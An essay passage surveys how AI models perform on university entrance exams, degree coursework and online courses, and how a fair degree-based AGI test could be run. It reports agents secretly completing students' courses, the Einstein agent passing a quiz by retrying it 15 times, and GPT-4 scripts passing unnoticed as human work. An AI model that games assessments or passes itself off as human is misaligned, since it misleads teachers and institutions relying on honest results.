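The robot's strong performance troubled her more. In a talk reported in BBC's *Ted 2017* (2017), she said she was "alarmed" that a robot which "could not read or understand" had beaten thousands of high-school students. She then tested the students' reading because she suspected that many of them were also getting marks without understanding the text.

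She argues that a high mark doesn't prove understanding, because the program outscored most candidates without understanding anything. The claim that it understood nothing relies on knowing how the program worked, which a competence-based test deliberately ignores. In this case, though, the separate marks alone would have given an examiner grounds for suspicion, because they showed an uneven pattern that the total hid. The robot got 77 out of 100 in multiple-choice world history, but only 3 out of 20 for a long history essay and 14 out of 50 for English listening.

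Her result also shows that a machine can meet the entrance requirements of several hundred Japanese universities without anything like general intelligence, so those requirements are not a sufficient test of it. The result counts less against Todai's requirements, which the robot did not meet.

### The same examination in 2026

By 2023, Arai thought that ChatGPT and the Todai Robot could probably pass together. ChatGPT would handle English and social studies, where it resembled her own system but had far more data, and the robot would handle mathematics, which needed clear reasoning. Language models later passed without the robot.

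The Tokyo company LifePrompt has tested ChatGPT on the University of Tokyo's entrance examination several times. According to Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities' entrance exams*, it failed in 2024. For the 2026 examination, LifePrompt used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking, and teachers from the cram school Kawaijuku marked the written answers. Asia News Network's *ChatGPT 'passes' U. of Tokyo's entrance exam with top score* (2026) reports that the model scored 503 out of 550 in the science examination. The best human admitted to Science III, which leads to medicine and is the hardest stream to enter, scored 453. In the humanities, the model scored 452 and the best human 434. ChatGPT's mark in science mathematics rose to 120 out of 120, from 38 the year before.

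Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 496 in science, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 also cleared the pass mark for every route, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores*. In world history, OpenAI's model earned only 25%, while Google's earned 80%. The markers found that the OpenAI model's answers showed knowledge but weak logical connections.

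The first stage of Japan's university entrance exams is now almost too easy to be informative. IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan's university entrance exams* (2026) reports that in January 2026 ChatGPT averaged 97% over 15 subjects of the national test that replaced the Center Test, with full marks in nine. The Todai Robot had scored 525 out of 950, or 55%.

A second test, with different markers, produced similar results. Nagase, the company behind the Toshin cram schools, gave the University of Tokyo's second-stage papers to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 on the days of the examination in February 2026. *2026 年東大二次試験、最新ＡＩが理三合格レベルを突破、９割に迫る* (2026) reports that all three scored at least 80% in both science and humanities, and that Claude came close to 90%. The usual minimum for admission is about 60% of the combined marks for the two stages. The models took a minute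 or two for a history paper and less than 20 minutes for mathematics.

Both companies sell AI products and have a reason to publicise high marks, but the margins are too wide for generous marking to explain. The improvement since 2016 is also larger than the difference in marks, because one model now answers every paper, whereas the Todai Robot needed a separate program for each subject. Nagase's staff typed in the questions and supplied the figures as images, and nobody had to translate physics problems into logic. The two strongest reasons for discounting the robot's marks therefore do not apply to these models.

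### From entrance examinations to degree courses

Entrance examinations cover what students learn at school, while Goertzel's test requires a university degree. Researchers began giving models university coursework soon after ChatGPT appeared.

Krüger and Gref (2023), in *Performance of Large Language Models in a Computer Science Degree Program*, tested language models on ten modules of a bachelor's degree at a German university of applied sciences. They gave each model one prompt and accepted its first answer. ChatGPT-3.5 averaged 79.9%, but it only narrowly passed data network management, with 51.9% against a pass mark of 50%. Krüger and Gref concluded that even the stronger GPT-4 would not complete the degree because of its limitations in mathematical calculation. The average does not represent the whole degree, because they could use only modules whose professors agreed and had no material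 from the first semester.

A much larger study came from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. In *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) collected 5,579 questions from 50 courses in science and engineering. The questions, in English and French, came from the university's past examinations, assignments and exercise sessions, and about 62% were multiple choice. The courses included between a third and two-thirds of the required courses in each of nine programmes.

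The researchers put every question to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in eight ways. Three asked for the answer directly, with or without an example or an instruction to act as an expert. Three had the model reason before answering, and two had it review and revise a first answer. GPT-4 averaged 55.9% when asked directly and 65.1% when asked to reason first. When the researchers took the most common of each model's eight answers to each question, GPT-4 scored 65.8% and GPT-3.5 scored 52.2%.

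The number of courses that GPT-4's most common answers would pass depends heavily on the pass mark. The next table gives, for five of the programmes, the share of courses in which those answers reached each threshold.

| Programme | 50% needed | 60% needed | 70% needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering, first year | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Physics, bachelor's | 100% | 56% | 33% |
| Computer science, bachelor's | 92% | 67% | 50% |
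| Computer science, master's | 100% | 83% | 50% |
| Data science, master's | 90% | 70% | 30% |

GPT-4 passed every physics course in the sample with a pass mark of 50%, but failed nearly half of them with a pass mark of 60%. Because a student has to pass nearly every course to graduate, the answer to the paper's title question was yes at the lower mark and no at the higher one, at least for the courses and questions that the researchers included.

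Borges and colleagues excluded about 57% of the material they first collected, mainly because the questions relied on diagrams, graphs or other images. They also left out laboratory work and projects, which have no single correct answer to mark against. They acknowledge that a real student's grade would depend on this work, and on rules such as penalties for wrong answers in multiple-choice tests.

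### One whole course in Illinois

The best evidence on how projects would have affected the results comes from a single course. *The Lazy Student's Dream* (Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik, 2025) used ChatGPT to do all the work for a third-year course in aerospace control systems at the University of Illinois in autumn 2024. The course set 115 pieces of work, including 92 homework questions, two midterm examinations, a final examination and three programming projects with written reports.

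The researchers followed a "minimal effort" protocol, meant to imitate a student who wants a grade without learning anything. They pasted each question into the free version of ChatGPT, either as a screenshot or in simplified notation, and changed only the formatting of its answers before submitting them. In a third variant, they first pasted in the lecture notes on the topic. The overall result comes from this variant, which did best, so a student who didn't provide the notes would have done a little worse. The researchers also let the model try again after the homework system marked an answer wrong.

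| Work | ChatGPT | Class average |
|---|---|---|
| Homework | 90.38% | 91.44% |
| Examinations | 89.72% | 84.81% |
| Projects | 64.34% | 80.99% |
| Whole course | 82.24% | 84.99% |

ChatGPT and the average student both got a B. The model scored higher than the class on the examinations but much lower on the projects. Its code usually performed the basic task but was poor at handling errors and integrating the parts of a system. Its reports included suspiciously precise figures without justification and used advanced methods the course had not covered.

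The marks in the table fit a course in which homework counts for 20%, examinations for 50% and projects for 30%. Without the projects, and with the other proportions unchanged, ChatGPT would have finished with 89.9% against a class average of 86.7%, putting it above average instead of slightly below. The EPFL figures exclude projects, so they probably overstate GPT-4's performance in the same way.

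The final examination also suited ChatGPT. Its automatically marked half reused homework questions with new numbers, and the written half consisted mostly of midterm problems with small changes. ChatGPT got 97.4% on the first half and 86.5% on the second. Puthumanaillam and colleagues tried giving it the solutions to the midterm problems beforehand, which would help most students a lot, but this made almost no difference.

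A committee at MIT (2026) reported in August that AI could already produce credible solutions to "almost any written assignment" in the undergraduate curriculum, including essays, proofs, science problems and code. When she released the report, MIT's president, Sally Kornbluth, called the situation a watershed for all of higher education (Kornbluth, 2026, *AI and education*).

This is the committee's judgement after five months of meetings and research, not a score, and a "credible" solution might get only a C. But the committee included professors from every school at MIT, who know what their own assignments demand. They say that AI has made some work less useful for assessment, including projects done outside class, and that students can now use AI coding tools to build nearly production-quality software in one term. The gap that ChatGPT left in the Illinois projects has probably narrowed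 a good deal since 2024.

The committee's recommended remedies include oral examinations and assignments that students must later discuss in class. Like Turing's viva voce, these check whether students understand the written work, which may no longer be their own.

### Old questions and new ones

The EPFL questions came from previous years, and any that had circulated online could have been in GPT-4's training data. Scores on past papers can also overstate a system's ability without contamination, because developers tune their systems on those papers. For example, the Todai English team's method for questions about the content of a passage answered 9 of 15 correctly on past papers but none of 5 on the 2016 mock examination, which paraphrased the passage more heavily and required more common sense. A program with a true success rate of 60% would miss five in a row only about 1% of the time.

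The 2026 Todai results come from a new examination, which guards against contamination. GPT-5.2 was released in December 2025, and candidates first saw the questions in late February 2026, so the model could not have trained on them. Nagase also ran its test as soon as each paper ended, before answers could spread online. The marks stayed high on this very difficult examination even though the timing ruled out the simplest form of contamination.

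The questions in a new paper are still partly familiar, because each paper resembles the published ones. Human candidates also spend years practising on this material, so this is hardly cheating. But a model may have seen nearly every published problem of a given type, many more than a human could, and its mark doesn't measure how well it would do on a type that nobody has written about.

### Partial credit and the best of eight

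Markers of mathematics usually give credit for correct working even if the final answer is wrong. In 2015, the Todai Robot's answers did not include working that a human marker could assess, so NII reported two marks for it in the humanities mathematics paper. With only final answers counted, it scored 12 out of 80, a deviation score of 41.4, which is well below average. With full credit for working, it scored 39, a deviation score of 59.2, which is well above average.

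At EPFL, open answers were graded as correct (1 point), mostly correct (0.66), mostly incorrect (0.33) or incorrect (0). A model whose every answer was "mostly correct" would score 66% and pass at a 60% threshold without getting any question completely right. A human student can pass that way too, and lecturers accept it because they expect the student to find the missing step with a hint, which may not be true of a model.

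GPT-4 also graded the open answers, including its own. To check its grading, 28 members of the teaching staff marked answers to 933 questions. GPT-4's marks were 2.75 points higher than theirs on average, but within individual courses the difference averaged 8.5 points and reached 26 in one. The grading error therefore has little effect on the university-wide average, but it could change whether a model passes a course when its score is near the pass mark.

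The EPFL study's most striking number is 85.1%, the share of questions that GPT-4 answered correctly with at least one of the eight prompts. Newspapers and lecturers might easily quote this as its score. Consider a student who guesses at random on multiple-choice questions with four options, and gets eight tries at each. The chance of at least one correct guess is

1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.90

or 90%, with no knowledge at all. GPT-4's eight answers were far from random, and the 65.8% from its most common answers shows that it knew a lot. But someone has to pick out the right answer from the eight, and that person supplies part of the ability. Borges and colleagues are clear about this. They offer the figure as an estimate of what a student could achieve who can recognise a correct answer but not produce one, which is a reasonable thing for a university to worry about. For a test of the machine, only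 the lower figure counts.

The Todai project made a milder selection of this kind when it took the best team's mark in each subject. Selection can raise the newest models' scores less, since a model that averages 97% on the national test could gain at most three percentage points from picking the best of several attempts. Partial credit cannot have inflated the perfect marks in mathematics either.

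The scoring of essays is still open to dispute. Kawaijuku's markers put OpenAI's model ahead of Google's in the science examination, while Nagase's put Claude first, Gemini second and GPT-5.2 last in both science and humanities. Nagase tested newer versions of Claude and Gemini, which may explain the reversal. But the two companies also did their own marking or hired markers, and neither had access to the university's examiners.

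### Better than whom?

In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar examination, which American lawyers take to qualify, with a score around the top 10% of candidates. *生成 AI の性能* (Yoshida, 2026), a set of University of Tokyo teaching slides from April 2026, still lists this result among the milestones of generative AI, with a warning that such models can get easy questions wrong.

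In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez found that the top-10% figure seemed to come from comparing GPT-4 with people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Most candidates take it in July. Many February candidates are retaking the exam after failing, and they score much lower. Martínez kept GPT-4's score and changed the comparison group.

| Compared with | Percentile, whole examination | Percentile, essays |
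|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | |
| July candidates | about 68th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

Compared with people who went on to become lawyers, GPT-4 was average overall and weak on the essays. The last row is the relevant one for the claim that "GPT-4 is as good as a lawyer", though it covers only performance on this examination.

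The Todai Robot's deviation scores have the same weakness. Its Center Test mark rose by 14 points between 2015 and 2016, but its deviation score fell from 57.8 to 57.1 because the average candidate's mark rose by 21 points. In 2013, the robot's total was below average, but it still scored high enough to pass at 404 of 744 private universities.

A percentile could be useful in a test for human-level AGI if researchers fixed the comparison group in advance, as Burnell and colleagues do with their representative sample of adults. For the 2026 Todai examination, the choice of group no longer matters because GPT-5.2 beat the highest mark among people admitted to the country's hardest course. It would come first in any group made up of them or of weaker candidates.

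### Questions that sort people

An entrance examination exists to put applicants in order. If a share p of the candidates answer a one-mark question correctly, their marks on it have a variance of

p × (1 − p)

An examination question separates applicants most when half of them get it right, and not at all when everyone does. Examiners therefore leave out questions that every eighteen-year-old can answer. This excludes most of what people have in common, including the everyday knowledge that nobody would think of testing in a university applicant.

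Questions that people find easy may be the informative ones for machines. Arai and Matsuzaki note that playing shogi, or Japanese chess, at a professional level seems to require more intelligence than sorting picture books, yet was easier for the AI of 2014. When they reviewed their robot's mistakes, they found that it had failed on problems that needed common sense, knowledge of the world or a grasp of the situation. The examination revealed these gaps more or less by accident, since it was designed to test subjects such as physics or English.

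At EPFL, questions that were harder for students tended to be harder for GPT-4 too. The model did worse on questions that lecturers had rated harder, and in bachelor's courses it did 38 percentage points worse on "very hard" questions than on "very easy" ones. But on some problems, mostly long derivations and calculations, students averaged between 50% and 90% while the model's answers were mostly or entirely wrong.

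Newer models have closed much of this gap, including in long calculations. The weaknesses that remained in February 2026 were odd by human standards. One Todai mathematics question asked candidates to draw a region on the plane. Claude worked out the formulas that define the region, which is the part that separates strong candidates from weak ones, but could not draw it. The Japanese history questions supply a historical source and expect candidates to explain the period in a historian's terms, but the models tended only to summarise the source.

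## AI agents in online courses and a blind marking experiment

In the examination studies from Tokyo, Lausanne and Illinois, people passed each question to the model and handed in its answers. Goertzel's online student would have to log in to the university's site by itself, see what was due, work through the lectures and submit everything on time for years. A chatbot that only replies to messages can't do that, but it might be possible for an agent, which is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a web browser.

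David Wiley's *An “AI Student Agent” Takes an Asynchronous Online Course* (2024) argued that the technology needed for an AI agent to take such a course already existed. Asynchronous courses have recorded lectures and no fixed class times, so a student may never meet the teacher, even by video. In August 2026, the New York Times reporters Dana Goldstein and Alan Blinder reported, in an investigation that The Indian Express republished, that a student could type "log in and complete my quiz" and an agent would do it. Agents could also watch lecture videos, write papers and discuss the reading with classmates. More than half of American college students had taken at least one online class in the previous year.

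Much of the investigation's evidence comes from teachers who noticed odd work. Karen Costa, who has taught online for nearly 20 years, began to wonder whether she was "just interacting with bots". She may well have been right, but a teacher can't tell from a suspicious essay whether an agent took the whole course or a student pasted in one answer from a chatbot. In the newspaper's own, narrower tests, reporters asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grammarly to write a paper on a student's behalf, and none of the tools refused.

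Anna Mills, who teaches English at the College of Marin, gave the AI agent in Perplexity's Comet browser access to a practice account on Canvas, the platform many universities use to run their courses. In *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces*, she reports that it "jumped right into completing quizzes." The agent could find a quiz and fill it in, but passing a course requires much more.

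### The Einstein agent

In February 2026, according to Futurism's *AI-bert Einstein*, a company called Companion.AI advertised an agent named Einstein that it promised would log in to Canvas every day, watch the lectures, write papers, join discussions and submit homework automatically. The company's founder, Advait Paliwal, called it "OpenClaw as a student", after a popular open-source agent. Futurism said it was unclear whether the company's claims were true.

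Others doubted that Einstein was much of a product. Stephen Downes reports that Michelle Kassorla tried it and found within minutes that it was just a wrapper over OpenClaw. Watkins, in *Einstein & The Rise of Nuisance Tech*, judged such agents too erratic and too niche to have much effect on education yet. In The Tulane Hullabaloo's *AI bot that submits homework for students starts an arms race*, the computer scientist Nicholas Mattei asks whether Einstein was "even real", but says the ability to act as a student inside Canvas is very real, or will be within six months.

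Paliwal withdrew Einstein within about a week. He told Inside Higher Ed that Instructure, which owns Canvas, had sent him a cease-and-desist letter, according to the extract in the UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in Wind Part 272* (2026). Other reports mention a complaint about his use of Einstein's name.

Before Einstein disappeared, a journalist enrolled in a free online introduction to statistics and had the agent take it. Einstein completed all eight modules and seven quizzes in less than an hour, with a perfect score. This is a real demonstration because the agent operated the course site as well as answering the questions.

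But Einstein took one of the quizzes 15 times. Suppose a multiple-choice quiz has four options per question, shows which answers were wrong and keeps the same questions on each attempt. A student who knows nothing can get full marks by the fourth attempt by trying each option in turn. A perfect score with unlimited attempts is therefore weak evidence that a student knows statistics. The course was also free and self-paced, with no teacher to read an essay or ask a question.

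### From one course to a whole degree

In a more demanding test, Kenneth Deans and three colleagues in South Carolina enrolled ChatGPT, running GPT-4, in an online master's course in health administration without the teachers or other students knowing. The chatbot wrote case studies and discussion posts, took 100-question quizzes and contributed to live sessions. Its final grade was 99.36, against a class mean of 97.70 and a median of 98.53, according to Newton's *An AI Chatbot Took A Graduate Course And Got An A*.

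This result is less impressive than it sounds because more than half the students scored above 98.5, so the course could hardly distinguish a good student from an average one. Newton suggests that the course was very easy, that cheating was rampant, that the teachers were reluctant to give low grades, or some mixture of these. Any of them would make an A weak evidence of ability.

The researchers also checked ChatGPT's grammar and verified its citations. This editing may have been light, but false references were among the most common faults of models at the time, and catching them removes a good reason for a low mark. Their press release, EIN Presswire's *ChatGPT Completes Graduate-Level College Course Undetected* (2025), emphasises that no detection software in place identified the work. According to Newton, however, the researchers could not confirm in the paper that the university used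 any.

In response to the Times investigation, Digital Trends asked whether a student could complete an entire degree without doing much of the learning. Nobody has documented an agent completing a whole degree. The nearest attempt is Pimbblet and Morrell's *Can ChatGPT pass a physics degree?* (2024), which used the examinations and coursework of a three-year physics degree at the University of Hull. The pass mark was 40%, and some modules had parts that a student had to pass separately.

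| Year | GPT-4's average | Modules passed | Reason for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55% | 4 of 6 | Laboratory work |
| Second | 69% | 4 of 6 | Laboratory work |
| Third | 64% | 5 of 6 | Oral examination on the project |

At Hull, the first year doesn't count towards the final grade, and the third counts for more than the second. With zero for the project, GPT-4's overall mark was 65%, enough for an upper second-class degree, which many British employers require of graduates. But GPT-4 failed the compulsory laboratory work in the first year, so it would never have reached the second, and Pimbblet and Morrell answer no to the question in their title.

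An online degree in a subject without laboratories would remove most of these failures. It might still include an oral examination, but the Hull result for that part is less informative than it looks. Pimbblet and Morrell gave GPT-4 zero without holding the examination, because they judged that it would certainly fail.

The 65% is also hard to credit to GPT-4 alone. Pimbblet and Morrell wanted to know how well a clever cheat could do with it, so they reworded questions, split them into parts, described diagrams in words and asked for longer answers when the first ones lacked detail. They point out that as university teachers they had an advantage over a typical student, and they also marked the work themselves.

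One of their examples, from early trials with an older model, shows how much a helper can contribute. They asked the model for the acceleration due to gravity at the height of the International Space Station. It set out the calculation correctly but gave 9.81 m/s², the value at the Earth's surface, instead of 8.64 m/s². When they asked it to show that the answer was 8.64, it did, but only someone who already knew the answer could have made that request.

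### Invented students at Reading

In the summer of 2023, two lecturers at the University of Reading submitted answers by GPT-4 to examinations in five modules, using accounts the university had created for 33 invented psychology students. Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*. The examinations were that year's ordinary take-home papers, for which real students could consult their notes and the internet.

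In short-answer papers, candidates answered four of six questions in up to 200 words each. The other papers required a 1,500-word essay. The researchers gave GPT-4 a standard prompt containing the question and submitted what it wrote, apart from removing reference lists and formatting the essays. They discarded no answers. This procedure is much cleaner than Hull's because nobody coached the model towards a better mark.

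Senior staff responsible for teaching had approved the plan unanimously, and the university paid for the extra marking. The markers, who were lecturers and trained PhD students, knew nothing about the plan. They saw anonymous scripts, about one in 19 of which GPT-4 had written. Scarfe and colleagues counted a script as detected if a marker flagged it for any kind of poor practice or misconduct, even if the marker didn't mention AI.

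| Module | Format | Students' scripts | GPT-4's scripts | GPT-4's scripts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year, A | Short answers | 295 | 16 | 1 |
| First year, B | Short answers | 294 | 16 | 2 |
| Second year, A | Short answers | 253 | 14 | 1 |
| Second year, B | Essay | 250 | 14 | 0 |
| Third year | Essay | 42 | 3 | 0 |
| All | | 1,134 | 63 | 4 |

Markers flagged 4 of the 63 scripts (6%) and mentioned AI in only two cases. They treated the rest as students' work.

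GPT-4's scripts also scored, on average, a little more than half a degree class (about five percentage points) above the students' scripts. Only 16% of students' scripts beat the median GPT-4 script in the same module. In one first-year module, GPT-4's advantage was close to a full class, and its typical mark was a first.

Scarfe and colleagues then drew random groups of real scripts, each the same size as the group of GPT-4 scripts in that module, and compared the medians. GPT-4's median was higher nearly every time in four modules, but only 19% of the time in the third-year module. Their headline figure of 83.4% is roughly the average of these five results, so it hides a possible weakness at the most advanced level, where they suggest that GPT-4 may have struggled with more abstract reasoning. That module had only three GPT-4 scripts, which is too few to support a firmer conclusion.

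Some of the real students may also have used AI, and Scarfe and colleagues had no way to estimate how many. If AI raised those students' marks, GPT-4's lead over students who worked alone was larger than reported.

### Markers as unknowing judges

The title of the Reading paper calls the experiment a "Turing Test" case study. That is fair in one respect, since GPT-4 had to answer the questions and pass as human, and the same scripts were used to test both. A marker who gave a GPT-4 script a first and raised no concern had judged it to be good psychology work and, by default, accepted it as written by a human.

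In an ordinary Turing test, answering well conflicts with seeming human, because a machine that shows too much knowledge reveals that it is a machine. In the Reading experiment, knowledge earned marks. The school warned its markers about answers that seemed "too good to be true", but most of GPT-4's scripts were about as good as the ones good students write every year.

Markers knew about ChatGPT, which was in the news daily and which staff had discussed in meetings. Some put examination questions into it to compare its answers with suspicious scripts. But they didn't know that anyone was testing them. In the game that Jones and Bergen ran, an interrogator knows that exactly one of two witnesses is a machine, can question both, and has to choose between them. A marker at Reading read one finished script at a time, couldn't ask questions, and was mainly there to give it a mark.

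This makes a large difference even if both judges are equally perceptive. Suppose that some feature of style appears in 60% of AI-written scripts and 10% of students' scripts. (These numbers are invented.) A judge who sees one script of each kind, and knows it, picks the one with the feature, or guesses if both or neither have it. She will be right

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.75

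or 75% of the time. Now give the same judge 1,000 scripts, of which 50 are AI-written. The feature appears in 30 of those and in 95 of the students' scripts. If she flags every script with the feature, 95 of her 125 accusations will be false. A conscientious marker who understood this would flag hardly any of them.

The 94% of scripts that escaped notice reflects both how well markers could tell the scripts apart and how unwilling they were to accuse someone, so it is not comparable to a win rate. To separate the two, the researchers could have given new markers pairs of scripts, one by a student and one by GPT-4, and asked which was which.

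The experiment is much stronger as an examination. Marking was anonymous, so the markers, unlike Flynn's teachers in Vienna, didn't know which candidate was the machine. The questions were live, and the same rubric applied to everyone. But the 33 accounts were only a convenient way to submit separate answers, and none was used to take a whole year of courses, let alone a degree. The marks show that GPT-4 could already write good first- and second-year psychology answers in 2023.

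### Running the online test properly

The online form of Goertzel's test needs a university's consent. At Reading, the people in charge of teaching approved the experiment, which was enough for a few dozen scripts, but a machine that spends years in online seminars also affects its classmates. The University of Iowa warns its instructors that an agent used by a student in a course can access the grades, discussion posts and list of participants. Classmates should know about that before the course starts and be able to choose a different group.

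For the same reason, the machine should enrol as a machine. Mills, who serves on the Modern Language Association's task force on AI, told 404 Media in *What's the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?* that we could decide to label bots as bots and build the infrastructure to do it. AI companies have resisted this. Perplexity told the Times that requiring agents to identify themselves would put students' privacy and security at risk. That argument doesn't apply to a machine with its own account, even if it holds for an assistant working in a student's account.

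The university can tell everyone that a machine is enrolled and still have its written work marked blind, by giving the work a candidate number, mixing it with other students' scripts and sending it to markers who don't teach the course. This would keep the best feature of the Reading experiment without giving the machine a false identity. Seminars and oral examinations can't be anonymous, so a second examiner from elsewhere should grade recordings of them.

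The developers would have to specify in advance which model, tools and type of memory the student consists of. Keeping to that specification would be difficult, because a degree takes far longer than a Turing test, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 before Jones and Bergen had finished studying it. If the company replaces the model every few months, the system that graduates may have little in common with the one that enrolled, and its progress may come from the engineers' work rather than its own coursework. The simplest rule would let the machine change through its coursework, for example by keeping notes, but forbid anyone to retrain or replace it. Developers might reasonably object that their student would be obsolete by graduation, but they could enter the newer model as a separate student, starting from the first year.

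Someone independent should log all human help, including less obvious kinds. Rewriting an answer counts, but so does restarting the agent when it gets stuck, choosing the better of two drafts or telling it that a deadline is near. The "minimal effort" protocol that Puthumanaillam and colleagues used in Illinois is a good start. For a degree, the machine could be allowed whatever help the university offers every student, such as a call to the IT desk, but not help from a developer who explains the assignment.

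Past papers are unsuitable because a model trained on the internet may have seen them, and so is a final examination that repeats the homework. Lecturers would need to write new assessments each term and keep them private until the machine sits them. They should also allow the machine no more attempts than human students get, a limit that would have stopped Einstein well before its fifteenth try. If the test is meant to show learning, they should also use unpublished material and set an examination before the course, as suggested earlier.

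Some online assignments will be awkward for an AI that is open about being a machine. The Times describes a statistics course at the City University of New York where students earned part of their participation grade by naming the clearest and "muddiest" concepts in each unit. A language model can write that it found confidence intervals muddy, but this may not describe anything that happened to it. Lecturers ought to decide beforehand whether to replace such tasks. Otherwise they will have to either reward the machine for making something up or penalise it for not being a person.

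The machine must also take the whole degree. At Hull, GPT-4 would have had a perfect record on a selection of 13 modules, but the other five stopped it from graduating. The university should name the degree before the machine enrols and allow no exemptions that it wouldn't give a human, including exemptions from projects, group work and any oral examination. Examinations must still be supervised, mainly to check that no person is helping the machine and that it uses only the permitted tools.

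Finally, the university has to set the marking rules, including pass marks, resits and the weight of each assignment, before it sees any results. Pimbblet and Morrell note that Hull's regulations could allow a student to graduate despite failing the final project, if it were the only failed module. An examiner who decides whether to allow this after the machine has failed its project is in effect deciding whether it gets a degree.

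I would be wary of relying on pass marks alone, even fixed ones, because nearly everyone in the South Carolina class got an A.

A university could add a useful control by submitting work from a simple program that only looks up passages in the textbook and joins them together. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA for a similar reason, to check that their interrogators could spot a weak machine. If the simple program passes a course, passing that course is not evidence of general intelligence.

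### Why covert cheating is no substitute

Students may already be secretly running something like this test thousands of times a year by having AI agents do their coursework. If one of them admitted after graduation that an agent had done all the work, it would be tempting to count that as a pass.

Nobody could check how much of the work the student did and how much the AI did. Pimbblet and Morrell describe a cheat who attends the laboratory sessions in person and leaves the rest to GPT-4. That student might well get the degree, but GPT-4 alone would have failed in the first year. A confession won't settle the matter, because people forget how often they made corrections. An agent's logs may also omit what its owner typed afterwards.

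At Brown University, the economist Roberto Serrano switched to take-home examinations after a mass shooting, as Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’*. The average on his midterm was 96, up from between the 60s and the 80s in earlier years, according to Svrluga (2026) in *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating*. Nearly half the class got full marks. A jump that large is good evidence that something had changed, but even a strong suspicion of cheating doesn't establish which answers came from a model, which model it was, or how many attempts it needed.

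Reports of successful cheating are also a biased sample. Suppose that 1,000 students each hand a 40-course degree to an agent that has a 90% chance of passing each course. As with the machine in the earlier example, only about 1.5% of the agents would pass everything, so 15 students would graduate. Some of them might boast about it later, but the other 985 students would have little reason to mention it, so agents would seem far more reliable than they were. A declared test avoids this bias because the university knows how many machines enrolled.

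If an agent secretly enrolled in a course fails it, the result is just as hard to interpret. The platform may have blocked the agent, or its owner may have become too nervous to continue before the final exam. An agent that has to hide that it is a machine must also pretend to be human, as in the Turing test, and Goertzel's test was supposed to make that pretence unnecessary.

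## The Metaculus definitions, which combine a Turing test with examinations

A supervised degree would take years, and people who forecast when AGI will arrive need a test that strangers can check more quickly. Metaculus, a website where users forecast future events and earn points for accuracy, has used two definitions of AGI for this purpose. Both combine a Turing test with examinations and a task that cannot be done on paper.

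The older definition dates from January 2020, when Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked when the first system would meet four criteria. The original wording, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, counted such a system as an AGI, and the word "weakly" was added later.

The first criterion is to reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would have won the Loebner Prize's silver medal. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, written in 2023, describes the 2018 final. Each of four judges questioned every program alongside a human for 25 minutes, and a program that fooled half the judges won silver. With so few judges, luck matters a good deal. If the judges can only guess, a program fools at least two of the four with a probability of

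1 − (1 + 4) ÷ 16 = 11/16

or about 69%. A perfect imitator would therefore miss the medal nearly a third of the time, while a program with a 20% chance of fooling each judge would win it 18% of the time. The word "reliably" presumably rules out a single lucky win.

The system must also score 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that grammar alone can't resolve. In "The bookcase didn't fit through the door because it was too wide", "it" means the bookcase, but if "wide" is changed to "narrow", "it" means the door. To tell which is meant, a reader has to know that a bookcase can't fit through a door that is narrower than it is.

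The third criterion uses the SAT, the American university admissions exam. The system must match the 75th percentile of students in mathematics, a score of 600 in 2016, working from images of the exam pages. Its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams, which limits contamination.

Finally, the system must learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen image, using the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play. This is the only criterion that directly tests learning. However, the limit applies only to playing time, so a model that has already read a walkthrough has an advantage.

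Metaculus described all four as easy for a typical college-educated person. That seems generous, since three-quarters of students miss the SAT mark by definition.

### The harder question

Matthew Barnett, another forecaster, wrote a more demanding version. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces it for a play-money prediction market. The Turing test lasts two hours, and participants can send images and audio as well as text. The judges are told to ask difficult questions and unmask the machine. The system must also control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions written for people.

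The other two criteria are examinations. The first is a multiple-choice benchmark by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that covers 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law. The system must average 90%, with at least 75% in every subject. The second requires the system to write correct programs for 90% of the interview-level problems in a benchmark called APPS, and only one answer per problem counts.

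By March 2026, the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* no longer included the 75% minimum. A system that scores 92% in 56 subjects and 30% in the last one averages 90.9%, so it would meet the new criterion but not the old one. The minimum would have exposed uneven marks like those that revealed the Todai Robot's limits. But it also made the question depend on the worst-written subject, because a candidate that knew everything would fail if more than a quarter of the official answers in one subject were wrong.

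### One system for everything

Both definitions require a single "unified" system. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or report its progress while it plays the game. Metaculus says this requirement is meant to exclude a set of specialised programs assembled for these tasks, not to add a test of introspection.

Without this rule, a pass would mean little, because a developer could enter a chatbot for the conversation and a game-playing program for the game, much as the Todai team used separate programs for different examination subjects.

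The rule was easier to apply in 2020 than it is now. A language model can call other programs and fluently explain what they are doing, so its explanation no longer shows that one system did the work. A reasonable approach would be to allow general tools, such as a calculator, and forbid anything built for the four tasks. Metaculus leaves disputes to a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses.

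### What joining the tests changes

Combining tests makes sense if too many machines without general intelligence pass each one alone. How much it helps depends on how many of those machines pass all of them.

In this example with invented numbers, 100 of 1,000 machines are AGIs. On each of four tests, 90% of the AGIs and 30% of the other machines pass, and the AGIs' failures are independent across tests. The table shows the results under different assumptions about the other machines.

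| Test | AGIs that pass | Others that pass | Chance that a machine that passes is an AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 90 | 270 | 25% |
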